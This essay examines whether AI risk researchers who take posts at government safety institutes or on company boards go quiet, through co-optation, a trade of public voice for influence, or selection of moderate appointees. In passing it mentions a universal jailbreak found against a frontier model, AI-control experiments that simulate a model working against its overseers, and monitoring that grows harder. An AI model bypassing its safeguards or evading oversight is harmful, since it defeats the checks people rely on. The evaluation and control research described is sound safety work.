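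OliviaJ distinguished two faults, one of emphasis and one of tone. Someone who fears extinction but talks mainly about fraud, because fraud is easier to raise with an official, gives listeners a false idea of what she thinks is important and why. OliviaJ considered this harmful even when the speaker does not intend to deceive. The fault of tone is a "missing mood". A speaker who calmly balances AI's immense potential against its immense risks may say nothing untrue, but a listener would not guess that she is frightened.

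Another objection in the dialogue is that researchers who leave their full beliefs unstated make it harder for everyone else to be honest. If ten worried experts brief a minister about fraud and cyber-attacks, the eleventh, who brings up extinction, looks like a crank. So even if each of the ten gained some influence by being tactical, together they might make the minister less likely to believe the warning they most wanted him to hear. For an appointee, this is a stronger objection than the charge of dishonesty, because she can't answer it by pointing to her own successes.

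Whether people lose access by speaking candidly is partly an empirical question. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argued that AI policy organisations worry too much about respectability. Alfour designed the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He thought that most politicians had never heard of the risk of extinction from AI and needed to be told about it, and that experts who treated this as a delicate problem of persuasion were mistaken.

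ControlAI's early results support him to some extent. It sent unsolicited emails to British MPs and members of the House of Lords, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement taking extinction risk from AI seriously, according to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a 2025 LessWrong post citing an interview with Alfour. One in three is a high rate for strangers. But politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average, and signing a statement carries little risk for a backbencher. ControlAI also had no position inside government to lose. Its results show that a blunt warning can persuade some politicians, but not that an official who gave the same warning in a newspaper would still be invited to the minister's next meeting.

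These critics wrote mostly about campaigners, think tanks and researchers. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI seems to have accused government appointees specifically of going quiet, so anyone applying the argument to Christiano or Irving has to supply part of it themselves.

### Capture by companies

The harshest recent criticism of this kind is about AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI put Christiano on the board of its nonprofit foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that AI leaders were warning at the time that progress was outrunning safety. One safety researcher resigned in protest from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where Christiano's ideas are influential. The researcher argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field over the previous decade, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect agreeing not to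 speak honestly about them. The researcher had also once been affiliated with OpenAI and admitted to having behaved with less integrity as a result. Another commentator thought Christiano had already given up his public voice by joining the government.

People had made this complaint about OpenAI long before. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, discussed a grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, that came with a board seat. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman doubted that OpenAI needed the money and concluded that it was really getting the funder's endorsement as a safety-minded project, an exchange he called "mutual validation".

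A company can advertise the people it recruits, and a government post can later make a researcher's name more useful to it. For example, when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it mentioned his "government experience spanning two administrations", though this is a fairly ordinary detail to include in an announcement.

Still, a government lacks some of the means a company has to keep former staff quiet, such as the power to take away their shares. OpenAI's standard exit agreement once barred former employees from disparaging the company, and those who broke it could lose the value of their shares. Christiano has acknowledged signing it when he left in 2021, though he says he held no OpenAI shares by the time he joined the US institute.

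Governments and companies also want different things from a safety researcher. OpenAI sells the models that its critics think are dangerous. A minister may want growth from AI and be irritated by talk of a pause, but he can also gain from a warning, as Burnham did when he was arguing for an international agreement. So evidence that companies have captured researchers is only weak evidence that governments have. Companies could still influence researchers who work for governments, though. For example, a UK AISI official might keep quiet so that OpenAI would go on sharing its models. In that case, better legal powers for the institute might help her more than looser rules on what staff can say.

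### What would count as evidence

Silence is better evidence of co-optation where no rule requires it. If an American official or a part-time adviser stops giving risk estimates even in a personal capacity, the speech rules can't be the whole reason. The selection of people with mild views can't explain it either, because they would have had nothing to stop saying. But the person could also have deliberately decided to stop speaking publicly in order to gain influence, which would explain the silence just as well as co-optation.

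What researchers say after they leave government is more useful evidence. Someone who kept quiet to follow the rules or protect her influence has much less reason to do so after leaving, and would probably speak as strongly as she did before taking the post, whereas someone who had acquired the institution's habits would probably stay mild. A researcher may also stay mild because she hopes for another government job or because she saw test results that reassured her, though the claim that she was reassured would be more convincing if she explained what changed her mind.

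The effectiveness trap should make people quieter gradually, because habits take time to form. An appointee who stops discussing her estimate in her first week is more likely to be following a rule or a plan. Christiano seems to have withdrawn from public debate at about the time he took his post, which is too early for habit to explain.

Thomson ended his essay with a story that also suggests a slow process. When someone asked Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, how to bring peace to the world, he supposedly replied that you should bring to Washington a few able men who believe peace is possible, work them until they no longer believe it, and then throw them out and bring in some more. If co-option works roughly this way, short appointments offer some protection, and most of the AI specialists have had them.

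It would also suggest co-option if appointees still criticised Chinese developers or careless companies harshly but went easy on their own ministers. Civil service rules would produce the same pattern among serving British officials, so this test works best on advisers and former officials.

The main reply to the co-optation argument is that its supporters can make it fit whatever Anna does. If she says nothing, they can say the government has silenced her. If she speaks out and keeps her job, she is a tame dissenter like Ball. If she speaks out after leaving, the government no longer minds, because she has lost her access. Thomson's essay already has this problem, since he thought the system had neutralised both the officials who kept quiet and Ball, who did not. He could answer that he was judging by results, and the war did keep escalating. But protesters outside government did not stop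 the escalation in those years either, and nobody would say that the government had co-opted them.

The public letter from UK AISI's directors to Burnham is weak evidence either way on whether government posts co-opt critics. A supporter of the co-optation view could dismiss its warning as stage-managed, because Burnham requested the letter and it helped his case for an international agreement. An opponent could say that a co-opted institute would never have written such a stark warning. A demand that Burnham had not already made, such as for a pause, would have counted against co-optation, but the directors were not allowed to make one.

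Former appointees are a fairer test of co-optation. If one of them calls for a pause that ministers have rejected and criticises the institute where she used to work, it would be unreasonable to still call her co-opted. Krueger, who has been outspoken since his time with the taskforce, looks like a counterexample, though he was there only briefly and never had much access to lose.

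## The case that insiders give up public voice for influence

An appointee may also have gone quiet on purpose. Suppose Anna, the invented researcher with a 15% estimate, decides before she starts at UK AISI to stop giving interviews, because she thinks she can reduce the risk more by advising ministers than by alarming newspaper readers. Nobody has co-opted her, at least not yet. She has given up her public voice to gain influence, and it matters whether she had to give it up and how much influence she got in return.

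The officials caught in Thomson's effectiveness trap told themselves much the same thing, so good intentions alone don't set Anna apart from them. She should also be able to say what she is giving up and what would make her take it back, and she should speak publicly again when she leaves.

### A division of labour

The clearest statement of this view comes from the online argument over Christiano's move to OpenAI's board in September 2026. One commenter had the impression that Christiano largely stopped posting where AI safety researchers talk to each other around the time he joined the US government, and concluded that he had "traded away his voice" years before joining the board. The commenter did not think this was necessarily bad. It seemed reasonable to them for some thoughtful people to argue for better decisions inside governments and big companies, even "at the cost of their public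 voice", while others stayed outside and tried to earn the public's trust as honest commentators.

This is weak as a claim about Christiano because the commenter infers his motive from the timing. He would have gone quiet at the same time if he had received cautious legal advice in his first week or had just been very busy.

It is better as a general argument. Ministers will confide in an adviser who has never embarrassed them, and an academic with no access to lose can say "extinction" on television. If each sticks to one job, the public gets a warning and the minister gets advice. The argument also implies that we should judge Anna's silence by how many equally credible people are still speaking. Her silence might do little harm if there are plenty, and a lot of harm if she was one of three.

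Elizabeth Warren, now a US senator, recalls getting similar advice in 2009 from Larry Summers, then President Obama's top economic adviser, when she was on a panel overseeing the bank bailouts. Summers told her that outsiders can say whatever they want but insiders do not listen to them. Insiders, he said, can push their ideas on powerful people as long as they never criticise other insiders.

The bargain Summers described does not require insiders to stay silent. Anna would not be criticising anybody in government if she told the public that she sees a 15% chance of losing control of AI, but she could hardly call for a pause that her minister has just rejected. If Summers is right, we would expect appointees to drop their policy demands but keep most of their warnings. An appointee who also stops giving warnings either has given up more than the bargain requires or is following some other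 rule.

Someone replied to the commenter by asking whether it wasn't crazy that the world makes people choose between public voice and influence, and that everyone accepts this. The division-of-labour argument offers no good answer, because it assumes that a person must choose. The conflict is partly real, since a minister will not confide in someone who may repeat the conversation on a podcast. But it also comes from employment rules that a government could change, as the difference between British and American officials shows.

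There are also too few people to divide the labour between. In the same discussion, someone who often wondered what Christiano would think of a new development asked whose posts to read now that he wrote so few. The closest substitute named was Geoffrey Irving, who posts much less than Christiano used to and had himself spent two years working for the British government.

Insiders' restraint can also limit what other people say. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Habryka and OliviaJ, includes a complaint about people in policy jobs who ask others not to mention their beliefs about AI or their connections to groups that worry about human extinction. Anna is entitled to give up her own voice, but if she asks her friends to keep quiet about what she thinks, they also speak less freely for the sake of her influence, and the people she advises know less about where her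 advice comes from.

### Holding a post and speaking anyway

Some insiders keep a public voice. David Matolcsi, who works for the European Union's AI Office, publishes essays about AI with a note that the views are his own and do not necessarily reflect those of EU institutions. One essay discusses a proposal for global coordination from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Such a disclaimer is little burden on the employer, though it probably works best for someone who is not well known enough to attract press coverage.

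Christiano's name makes headlines, and he has spoken bluntly from inside OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Constantin reported that Christiano, still a director two months later, said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". He may also have kept his government role. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from certain matters as a "Senior Technical Advisor", which was his title at CAISI. This implies that he still held the role when he joined the board, although Axios described it in the past tense.

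Christiano's bluntness on a company board shows that an institution will sometimes tolerate a director who says its industry is endangering everyone. But a company board differs from a government institute, so his bluntness there doesn't show what he could have said as a full-time official in 2024.

Even when insiders speak publicly, some listeners discount their warnings. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, thought that Christiano's board seat undermined his words, and asked why people who really believed AI might wipe out humanity would not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. This is a weak argument against Christiano, who joined the board to reduce that risk. But many readers will react as Wilkins did, so insiders who speak may persuade fewer people than they would have from a university. Others will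 find them more credible, since a director of an AI company has little to gain by frightening the public.

Instead of choosing between silence and full candour, an insider can speak more mildly and admit it. People discussing Christiano's September statement understood that he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director. One of them thought this was useful to know, because readers could then estimate what he would otherwise have written. If Anna tells people that her job makes her sound calmer than she is, they lose less information about her views than if she lets them think she has calmed down.

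Dean Ball has described unusually directly how he adjusted his tone. He is only a comparison case, because he writes about AI policy and is not an AI risk researcher. He had not built his reputation on warnings of catastrophe and had none to withdraw. After a period on the White House staff, he returned to being a think tank scholar, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. In the announcement, *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he had always tried to match the "tone and tenor" of his public communication to his role. At the White House, he says, Washington insiders routinely told him he was abnormally frank. He wrote that the way he spoke there was still "markedly distinct" from the way he wrote after he left.

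Ball's account fits the influence view fairly well. He deliberately changed how he sounded and changed it again after he left, which is supposed to be difficult for people who have absorbed an institution's habits. But he describes only his tone, and does not say whether he ever dropped a position to keep his standing. His account also doesn't rule out the effectiveness trap, since someone in it would also report that each decision was his own.

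Ball's terms at OpenAI are better evidence on whether taking a job has to conflict with speaking publicly. Nobody at the company approves what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in his forthcoming book, and he says he would not have taken the job without that independence. The exceptions he listed were matters such as lawsuits, unreleased products and other confidential plans. So a sought-after recruit can bargain over his public voice before he signs, at least with a private company. But Ball expects few stark disagreements, because he thinks he and OpenAI's leaders share many aims, and an employer risks little by granting independence to someone who mostly agrees with it.

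### What Irving says the job achieved

If appointees trade public voice for influence, they should have some identifiable influence. The best first-hand account from a full-time appointee is Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in May 2026, shortly before leaving UK AISI to move back to California for family reasons. He called the job his favourite to date and made three claims about influence.

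Irving says that within days of arriving he was asked to comment on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, to make sure the technical details were right. AI companies made these voluntary promises at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. The signatories undertook to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The exact wording matters because the promise to stop is conditional, and an outside campaigner would have had little chance to edit it. The dates fit his account, since he officially started in April 2024 and Britain co-hosted the summit. The claim that he was consulted rests on his word, and he does not say which phrases, if any, he changed.

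Irving also wrote that UK AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model had received "wide pick-up" in the British government, other governments and the outside community. The evaluation is public, but the claim that other governments used it rests on Irving's account. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article about a later round of tests, independently supports the more modest claim that outsiders take the institute's tests seriously. It described UK AISI as a trusted evaluator with immense technical expertise.

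The same article also shows how little the institute could require of OpenAI. Its testers took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a general way to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version was safe. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. UK AISI had enough influence to get a response from the company, but not enough to ensure that it could check the repair before the model was released.

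Irving's last claim is that much of the activity goes on "behind the scenes", and he adds, "I assure you it is happening". Because this activity is private, the claim rests almost entirely on his word, though some public facts make it believable. Leung works for the institute and advises the prime minister, and in November 2026 Burnham asked the institute's directors to publish their letter about the risks. These facts show that UK AISI's staff have access to decision-makers, but not that this access changed any decisions.

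Irving's account complicates Thomson's view that officials kept quiet because speaking up would use up their standing. Irving found that when UK AISI got results from its freedom to do things differently, people in government gave it more freedom. His own role also grew. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on narrow technical questions, and by the end he spent about 80% on broad ones. But the freedom he describes is in how to run a research institute, and it may not extend to contradicting a minister in the press.

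None of this shows that insiders gained influence by staying silent. Irving never says that he kept quiet in order to be consulted about Seoul, and the request came so early that his discretion in the job can hardly have been the reason. His expertise is a more likely one. Also, the Mythos results had their effect because the institute published them.

### How a warning passes from a person to an institution

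An appointee who stops giving personal warnings may be helping to produce official ones. Suppose Anna suspects that people will soon be unable to tell what advanced AI systems are doing. She would write a signed essay if she worked at a university, but at UK AISI she proposes an experiment. Colleagues run it on several companies' models, others check the statistics, and the institute approves the result and publishes it under its own name. A minister can then quote the finding in a speech without having to defend Anna or her 15% estimate.

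In December 2026 UK AISI published the report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A few years earlier, individual researchers gave this sort of warning in blog posts, and newspapers could present it as one worried person's opinion. The warning now has the backing of a government laboratory that has tested the systems, and it no longer depends on any one scientist staying in the job.

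An institution is unlikely to publish a researcher's personal estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, and a civil service body cannot demand a pause that ministers oppose. An institution can also end up emphasising the dangers that are easier to test for. Irving explained that UK AISI could study misuse for biological attacks by trying to break defences that companies had already deployed. When it began work on AI control, or containing a model that may be working against its overseers, no developer had any such defences, so staff had to simulate them in games between attacking and defending teams. An institute that reports what it has measured will therefore find it easier to warn about misuse than about loss of control, even if its scientists fear loss of control more.

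The institution can also stop publishing. A scientist who gave up her own platform because she expected to speak through CAISI's reports lost that outlet too when the center stopped releasing its findings about particular models in 2026. Trading a personal voice for an institutional one is much safer when the institute has a firm right to publish, which neither of these institutes seems to have.

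If Anna gives up interviews to write unsigned reports, she counts as having moderated, but the public may be hearing more about the danger than before, from a source it trusts more. To judge whether the post deprived the public of a warning, we would have to look at what the institute published while she was there and estimate how much of it would have appeared without her.

### Weighing influence against persuasion

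The exchange comes down to an inequality. Anna should keep quiet if

influence gained inside by keeping quiet > public persuasion lost by keeping quiet.

The left side includes only the influence that depends on her silence, not the influence she would have had anyway as the only person in the room who understands the test results.

Suppose Anna wants a law that makes testing of advanced models compulsory. Speaking out in public would raise the chance of such a law by 1 percentage point. If she works in government and says nothing in public, there is a 10% chance that the minister follows her advice at the decisive moment, which would make the law 30 points more likely. Her advice then adds 3 points on average. If she keeps the job but also speaks out, the minister trusts her less, and the chance that he follows her advice falls to 6%, so her advice adds only 1.8 points. Silence therefore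 gains 1.2 points through influence and loses 1 point through public persuasion, so she should keep quiet.

The result is close, though. If her real chances of persuading the minister are 8% and 4.8%, silence gains only 0.96 points and she should speak. She would then have been wrong to stay silent because she overrated her influence by a quarter, which is not a large error when guessing how a minister will respond.

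Whether Anna should take the job at all is a separate calculation, because somebody else will do it if she refuses. Suppose her replacement would keep quiet and have a 7% chance of persuading the minister, worth 2.1 points. Anna could then stay outside and add her 1 point of persuasion, for a total of 3.1, slightly more than the 3 points she would achieve as a silent official. On these numbers, dividing the work between insiders and outsiders is a good idea, but Anna should be an outsider. She should take the job only if she is a much better adviser than the next candidate, or if her public voice is easy to replace.

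A British official has less choice than this suggests, because accepting the post settles the question of a pause for her under the speech rules. An American official or a part-time adviser can decide how much to say after taking the job.

The value of public persuasion also changes over time. In *robo's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user robo (2024) argued that people worried about AI had made a big mistake between 2013 and 2023. They wanted to stop anyone building dangerous AI, but responded by researching how to build AI. They thought it gauche to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be somewhat receptive to regulation. robo expected a moment when 40% of people would realise that AI could take over, and saw almost nobody planning for it. robo called the post a lukewarm take from the gut, but the point about timing seems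 right. A well-known expert who is free to speak can achieve more when the public is ready to listen, so a silence that made sense in 2024 may no longer make sense by 2026. An appointee who weighed the trade-off only once, on joining, would not notice the change.

### Insiders judge their own influence

Anna is badly placed to estimate her own influence. Ministers thank their advisers whether or not they intend to follow the advice. A changed paragraph in a communiqué can feel like a victory to somebody who spent three weeks on it. She cannot see what would have happened without her. And if she concludes that she has little influence, she will have to admit that she gave up her public voice and a much higher salary for very little.

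Irving had a reason to describe the job as influential, since his essay partly serves to invite experienced researchers to apply for his position. He was also leaving, which gave him less need to please his employer, though he planned to stay on as an adviser. The most persuasive passage here is his admission of a misjudgement. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, where researchers have deeper access to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames "AI lab blinders" and "a dose of groupthink". So a capable and honest researcher overrated the value of his access and realised this only after he had moved. People inside governments could easily overrate their own access in the same way.

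Outsiders who look for an insider's influence often fail to find it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, and years later someone publicly asked what the funder had done with it. One reply said that its representative, Holden Karnofsky, had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is hard to establish what difference anyone makes on a board. That difficulty may well be real, but it would also exist if a director had achieved nothing.

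The public record of these appointees' influence is probably skewed as well, and it comes mainly from people who have a reason to believe in that influence. A serving official can mention that her institute's results were popular abroad, but she can't easily say that the minister ignored her three times last year, because that would criticise him and reveal confidential advice. Confidentiality also hides successes, such as a company quietly delaying a dangerous release after a private warning, so the appointees could have more influence than outsiders know.

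In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same standard would suit insiders who say they have influence. Irving's essay contains at least one result that outsiders could check. No developer had protections against a misbehaving model when UK AISI began its research on AI control, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor for misbehavior. Irving was pleased about this, but he did not claim that the institute had caused it.

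## The case that governments choose moderate people rather than change them

Governments may appoint the less alarming people among those who warn about AI, and remove anyone who becomes a political liability. Officials would then sound milder than researchers outside government even if no official had changed their public positions. The co-optation and influence views, by contrast, both assume that appointees change once they take the job, either because they absorb the institution's caution or because they decide that caution is worth it.

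### Ten researchers and three posts

Imagine ten AI risk researchers whose published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%, an average of 20%. The four most worried also want a pause. A minister has three posts to fill and appoints the researcher at 3%, the one at 5% and one of the two at 10%. A year later a journalist asks all ten for their views, and they repeat what they said before.

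The three officials average 6% and the seven outsiders 26%. No official wants a pause, but four of the outsiders do. These officials had already expressed moderate views before they took office, so the differences don't show that working for the government makes researchers complacent.

Removals can have the same effect. Suppose the minister had first appointed the researchers at 3%, 10% and 45%, found the last one embarrassing, and replaced her with the one at 5%. The average in office would fall from about 19% to 6%, again without anyone changing their mind.

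The minister could end up with more moderate candidates without considering their estimates. If the three most worried researchers all work for a company that is suing the government, and he refuses to hire from that company, the average estimate among the remaining candidates drops from 20% to about 9%. Many British researchers who want to campaign for a pause also presumably never apply, because they would have to stop campaigning when they joined the civil service.

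If governments choose moderate people rather than change them, the appointments do little harm to public debate, because the most worried researchers are still outside government and free to speak. They do more harm to the minister, who may not realise that the three experts he hears from are much less worried than their field as a whole.

### The reaction to Christiano's appointment

Christiano's appointment in 2024 does not fit this pattern well. The Biden administration hired him although he had given some of the field's best-known estimates of the chance of catastrophe. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) used the word "doomer", a mocking term for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, in its headline. It also quoted a podcast in which he had given even odds of doom soon after AI reached human level.

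VentureBeat had also reported in March that staff members and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over his coming appointment. They feared that he would compromise the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the long-term future of humanity. One source complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, reportedly because Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, wanted it.

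The story relies on at least two anonymous sources. VentureBeat did not report how many people had threatened to resign or whether the sources worked at NIST. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment and published before any of them had replied. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement a month later, NIST's director said she was "very pleased to welcome" the new leadership team and did not mention any objections, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

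Some of the unease seems to have been as much about the work as about Christiano. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's tasks on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be apprehensive about testing for "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if NIST was going to lose its best scientists over the appointment.

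Raimondo appointed him anyway. A government screening out alarming people would have had a good excuse to drop him, so the episode counts against the simplest form of the selection view. But it also shows that appointing a "doomer" had political drawbacks that another minister might not have accepted.

Selection may still have affected which job Christiano got. The department announced five appointments that day. Christiano was to design and run tests. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was to communicate the institute's vision to the outside world, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to lead its dealings with civil society. If an institute gives its most worried member a technical job and has others speak for it, its public statements will sound calmer than he is. But almost any organisation would divide the work between a computer scientist and a political scientist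 this way, so the assignments are weak evidence of selection.

Governments do not always prefer mild candidates. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the Biden administration focused strongly on existential dangers, so Christiano's record of worrying about them may have helped him. Britain made Hogarth chair of its taskforce two months after he published an article urging the world to slow the race towards "God-like AI".

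### Why Burns lost the job

Burns's removal in April 2026 looks more like selection. He had been chosen to direct CAISI, and the administration replaced him within days. His removal would be evidence of selection if officials objected to his worries about AI risk. But they may have removed him because he had worked for Anthropic, in which case it would mainly be evidence of a dispute between the government and that company.

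Most of the reporting links Burns's removal to his former employer, Anthropic. MeriTalk noted that he had worked there since December 2024, and that the company was in a legal battle with the administration after telling the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) attributed the removal "in part" to antipathy towards Anthropic. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that "many believe" Burns was removed because of hostility to Anthropic, and asked for the specific justification. His letter cites press reports for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

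There may also have been confusion over procedure. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. The Commerce Department official in Mitchell's report thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change of plan.

None of these accounts mentions anything Burns had said about AI risk. But officials may have inferred Burns's beliefs from the job at Anthropic, because the administration's quarrel with the company was partly about ideas. Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2026, according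 to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them.

The best evidence against a purge of worried researchers is that Christiano kept his job. The press had been calling him a doomer for two years, so a White House looking for people who feared an AI takeover would have found him easily. Transformer still listed him as CAISI's head of AI safety that summer. He had come from OpenAI and a nonprofit, not from Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because a director is more visible than a head of AI safety, and an administration might tolerate fears in a specialist that it wouldn't accept in a director.

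The timing also makes it less likely that Burns lost his job because of his views. Sacks had left his post in March. By early May the administration was considering government evaluation of advanced models before release, because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Goldman reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to approving a new drug. So officials were becoming more worried about AI at about the time Burns lost his job, though more about cyberattacks than human extinction.

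The reports therefore support the claim that Burns's former employer was at least part of the reason. They don't show whether the administration punished him for his views, because the people who made the decision have not explained it publicly.

Even a ban on one company's staff could make officials more moderate on average, as it did in the invented example. VentureBeat had earlier reported on the number of effective altruists in AI safety circles, including at Anthropic. A White House that will not hire from Anthropic excludes many candidates who worry about an AI catastrophe, even if it never asks candidates for their views. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a different background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research.

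### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned in July after about three months. There is no good evidence that his departure and Burns's form a pattern of the White House removing people who said the wrong thing. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). An official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

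This explanation is plausible but not entirely satisfying. When the department announced Fall in April, it called him "the next Director" and did not describe the job as temporary. Khanna went further, writing in a letter that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. But earlier in the same letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, and neither Axios nor The Next Web reported that anybody had forced Fall out or connected his departure to anything he had said. Fall was also an administrator who was not known for warning about AI, so his case tells us little about what happens to people who are.

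Such high turnover may still affect who applies next. The Next Web wrote that the departures of Burns and Sacks, neither of which came with a detailed public explanation, had fed a sense that AI policy jobs in this administration were "unusually precarious". A researcher at an AI company considering CAISI would have to give up a large salary for a post that might last four days. People with a secure job to go back to, or with friends in the administration, can take that risk more easily, and they may not be the people most worried about AI risk.

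### Softening before applying

Selection becomes harder to recognise if candidates know about it. Suppose Anna, the invented researcher with a 15% estimate, decides in 2024 that she wants a government job in a year or two. She stops mentioning her estimate, turns down a podcast, and starts writing about "serious risks" instead of extinction. When the government appoints her in 2026, her recent record is mild, and she sounds the same in office.

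The prospect of a government post led Anna to moderate her public statements two years before she was appointed. Anyone comparing only her statements just before and just after the appointment would wrongly conclude that the government had picked a moderate. She moderated in public as much as someone who goes quiet on the first day in the job.

Hoping for a government post could have a larger overall effect on researchers' public positions than holding one, because many more people want these posts than get them. If thirty researchers soften their language in the hope of getting one of three jobs, the public loses the frank views of all thirty, and twenty-seven of them gain no influence in return.

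Candidates have some reason to behave this way. Reporters had found Christiano's podcast remarks by the day of his appointment, so anyone who hoped to follow him could see that an old estimate might end up in a headline. But he got the job, so an ambitious researcher could equally conclude that frankness does no harm. Candidates could draw a different lesson from Burns's removal, since his sixteen months at Anthropic could not be deleted like a blog post.

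It is unclear how many people soften their public record to get appointed. The closest testimony is a complaint, in a dialogue between Habryka and OliviaJ, that people in policy jobs ask others to keep quiet about their beliefs and connections. Those people already had their jobs and were hiding their beliefs from colleagues, which is not quite the same as toning down a public record to get hired. But the complaint does suggest that some people in this field think a reputation for worrying about extinction hurts a career in government.

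### What selection can and cannot explain

If a government chose an appointee because she was moderate, her public statements should be moderate before the appointment, in office and after she leaves. If she softened them to get the job, her statements from several years earlier should be stronger, and she might become blunter again once she no longer wants a government post.

If a researcher gave strong warnings right up to her appointment, the government cannot have simply chosen someone who already sounded moderate to the public. It may still have chosen someone who was moderate by the standards of AI risk researchers. In the group of ten, a journalist would probably see the researcher at 20% as a doomer, even though she is exactly average among her peers. Selection could explain why a minister preferred her to the colleague at 60%, but not why she stopped saying 20% once she had the job.

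Governments might also choose people for their discretion rather than their low estimates of the risk. Two researchers may both put the risk at 30%, but one writes technical posts for a few thousand specialists and the other goes on television to demand a pause. A minister will probably find the first easier to work with. That researcher may then fall silent on taking the job because the rules require it and she doesn't much mind, whereas the campaigner would have refused the post or broken the rules. Selection and the speech rules both contribute to the silence here.

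The most direct test would compare appointees with the candidates governments turned down. But shortlists for these jobs are not public, and outsiders cannot tell whether a government rejected every candidate with alarming views or whether no such candidate applied.

Selection can even make it look as if a post led a researcher to speak publicly less often when it had no effect. Governments tend to notice people when they are prominent. A researcher who normally gives four interviews a year might give ten in the year after a famous chatbot comes out, attract a minister's attention and get a government post. If she then goes back to four, she is giving 60% fewer interviews than in the year before her appointment, but as many as usual. To avoid this mistake, we need to compare her time in office with several earlier years, not just the year before her appointment.

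## Paul Christiano's public statements from 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano's case is the best documented of the eight. He published detailed estimates of the chance of catastrophe a year before the US government hired him, and published new ones in the autumn of 2026. He seems to have published none in between.

### The estimates of 2023

In the April 2023 blog post with the 22% figure, Christiano answered several versions of a question people often asked him, about how likely AI was to turn out really badly. He had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. His answers were:

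- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years

The three figures overlap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a LessWrong post, lists their parts. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The full 22% takeover risk makes up just under half of the 46%, which also includes the 9% and another 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as society going crazy after AI arrives.

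When Christiano was appointed, reporters quoted the even odds of doom he had given on Bankless, a technology podcast (Fortune, 2023). That figure sounded worse than his 22% estimate for an AI takeover, but it is close to his 46% estimate that humanity will irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

He also warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A change as small as 22% to 18% would therefore not be evidence of how a government job had affected him.

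In replies under the post, he said the 22% depended on people trying to prevent a takeover. With no policy effort at all, he thought the chance would be perhaps 50%. He was not convinced that takeover was a strong default, and said he had very little idea how real a problem it would turn out to be. He was worried, but less pessimistic than some others in the discussion, who gave figures of 80% or more for similar outcomes.

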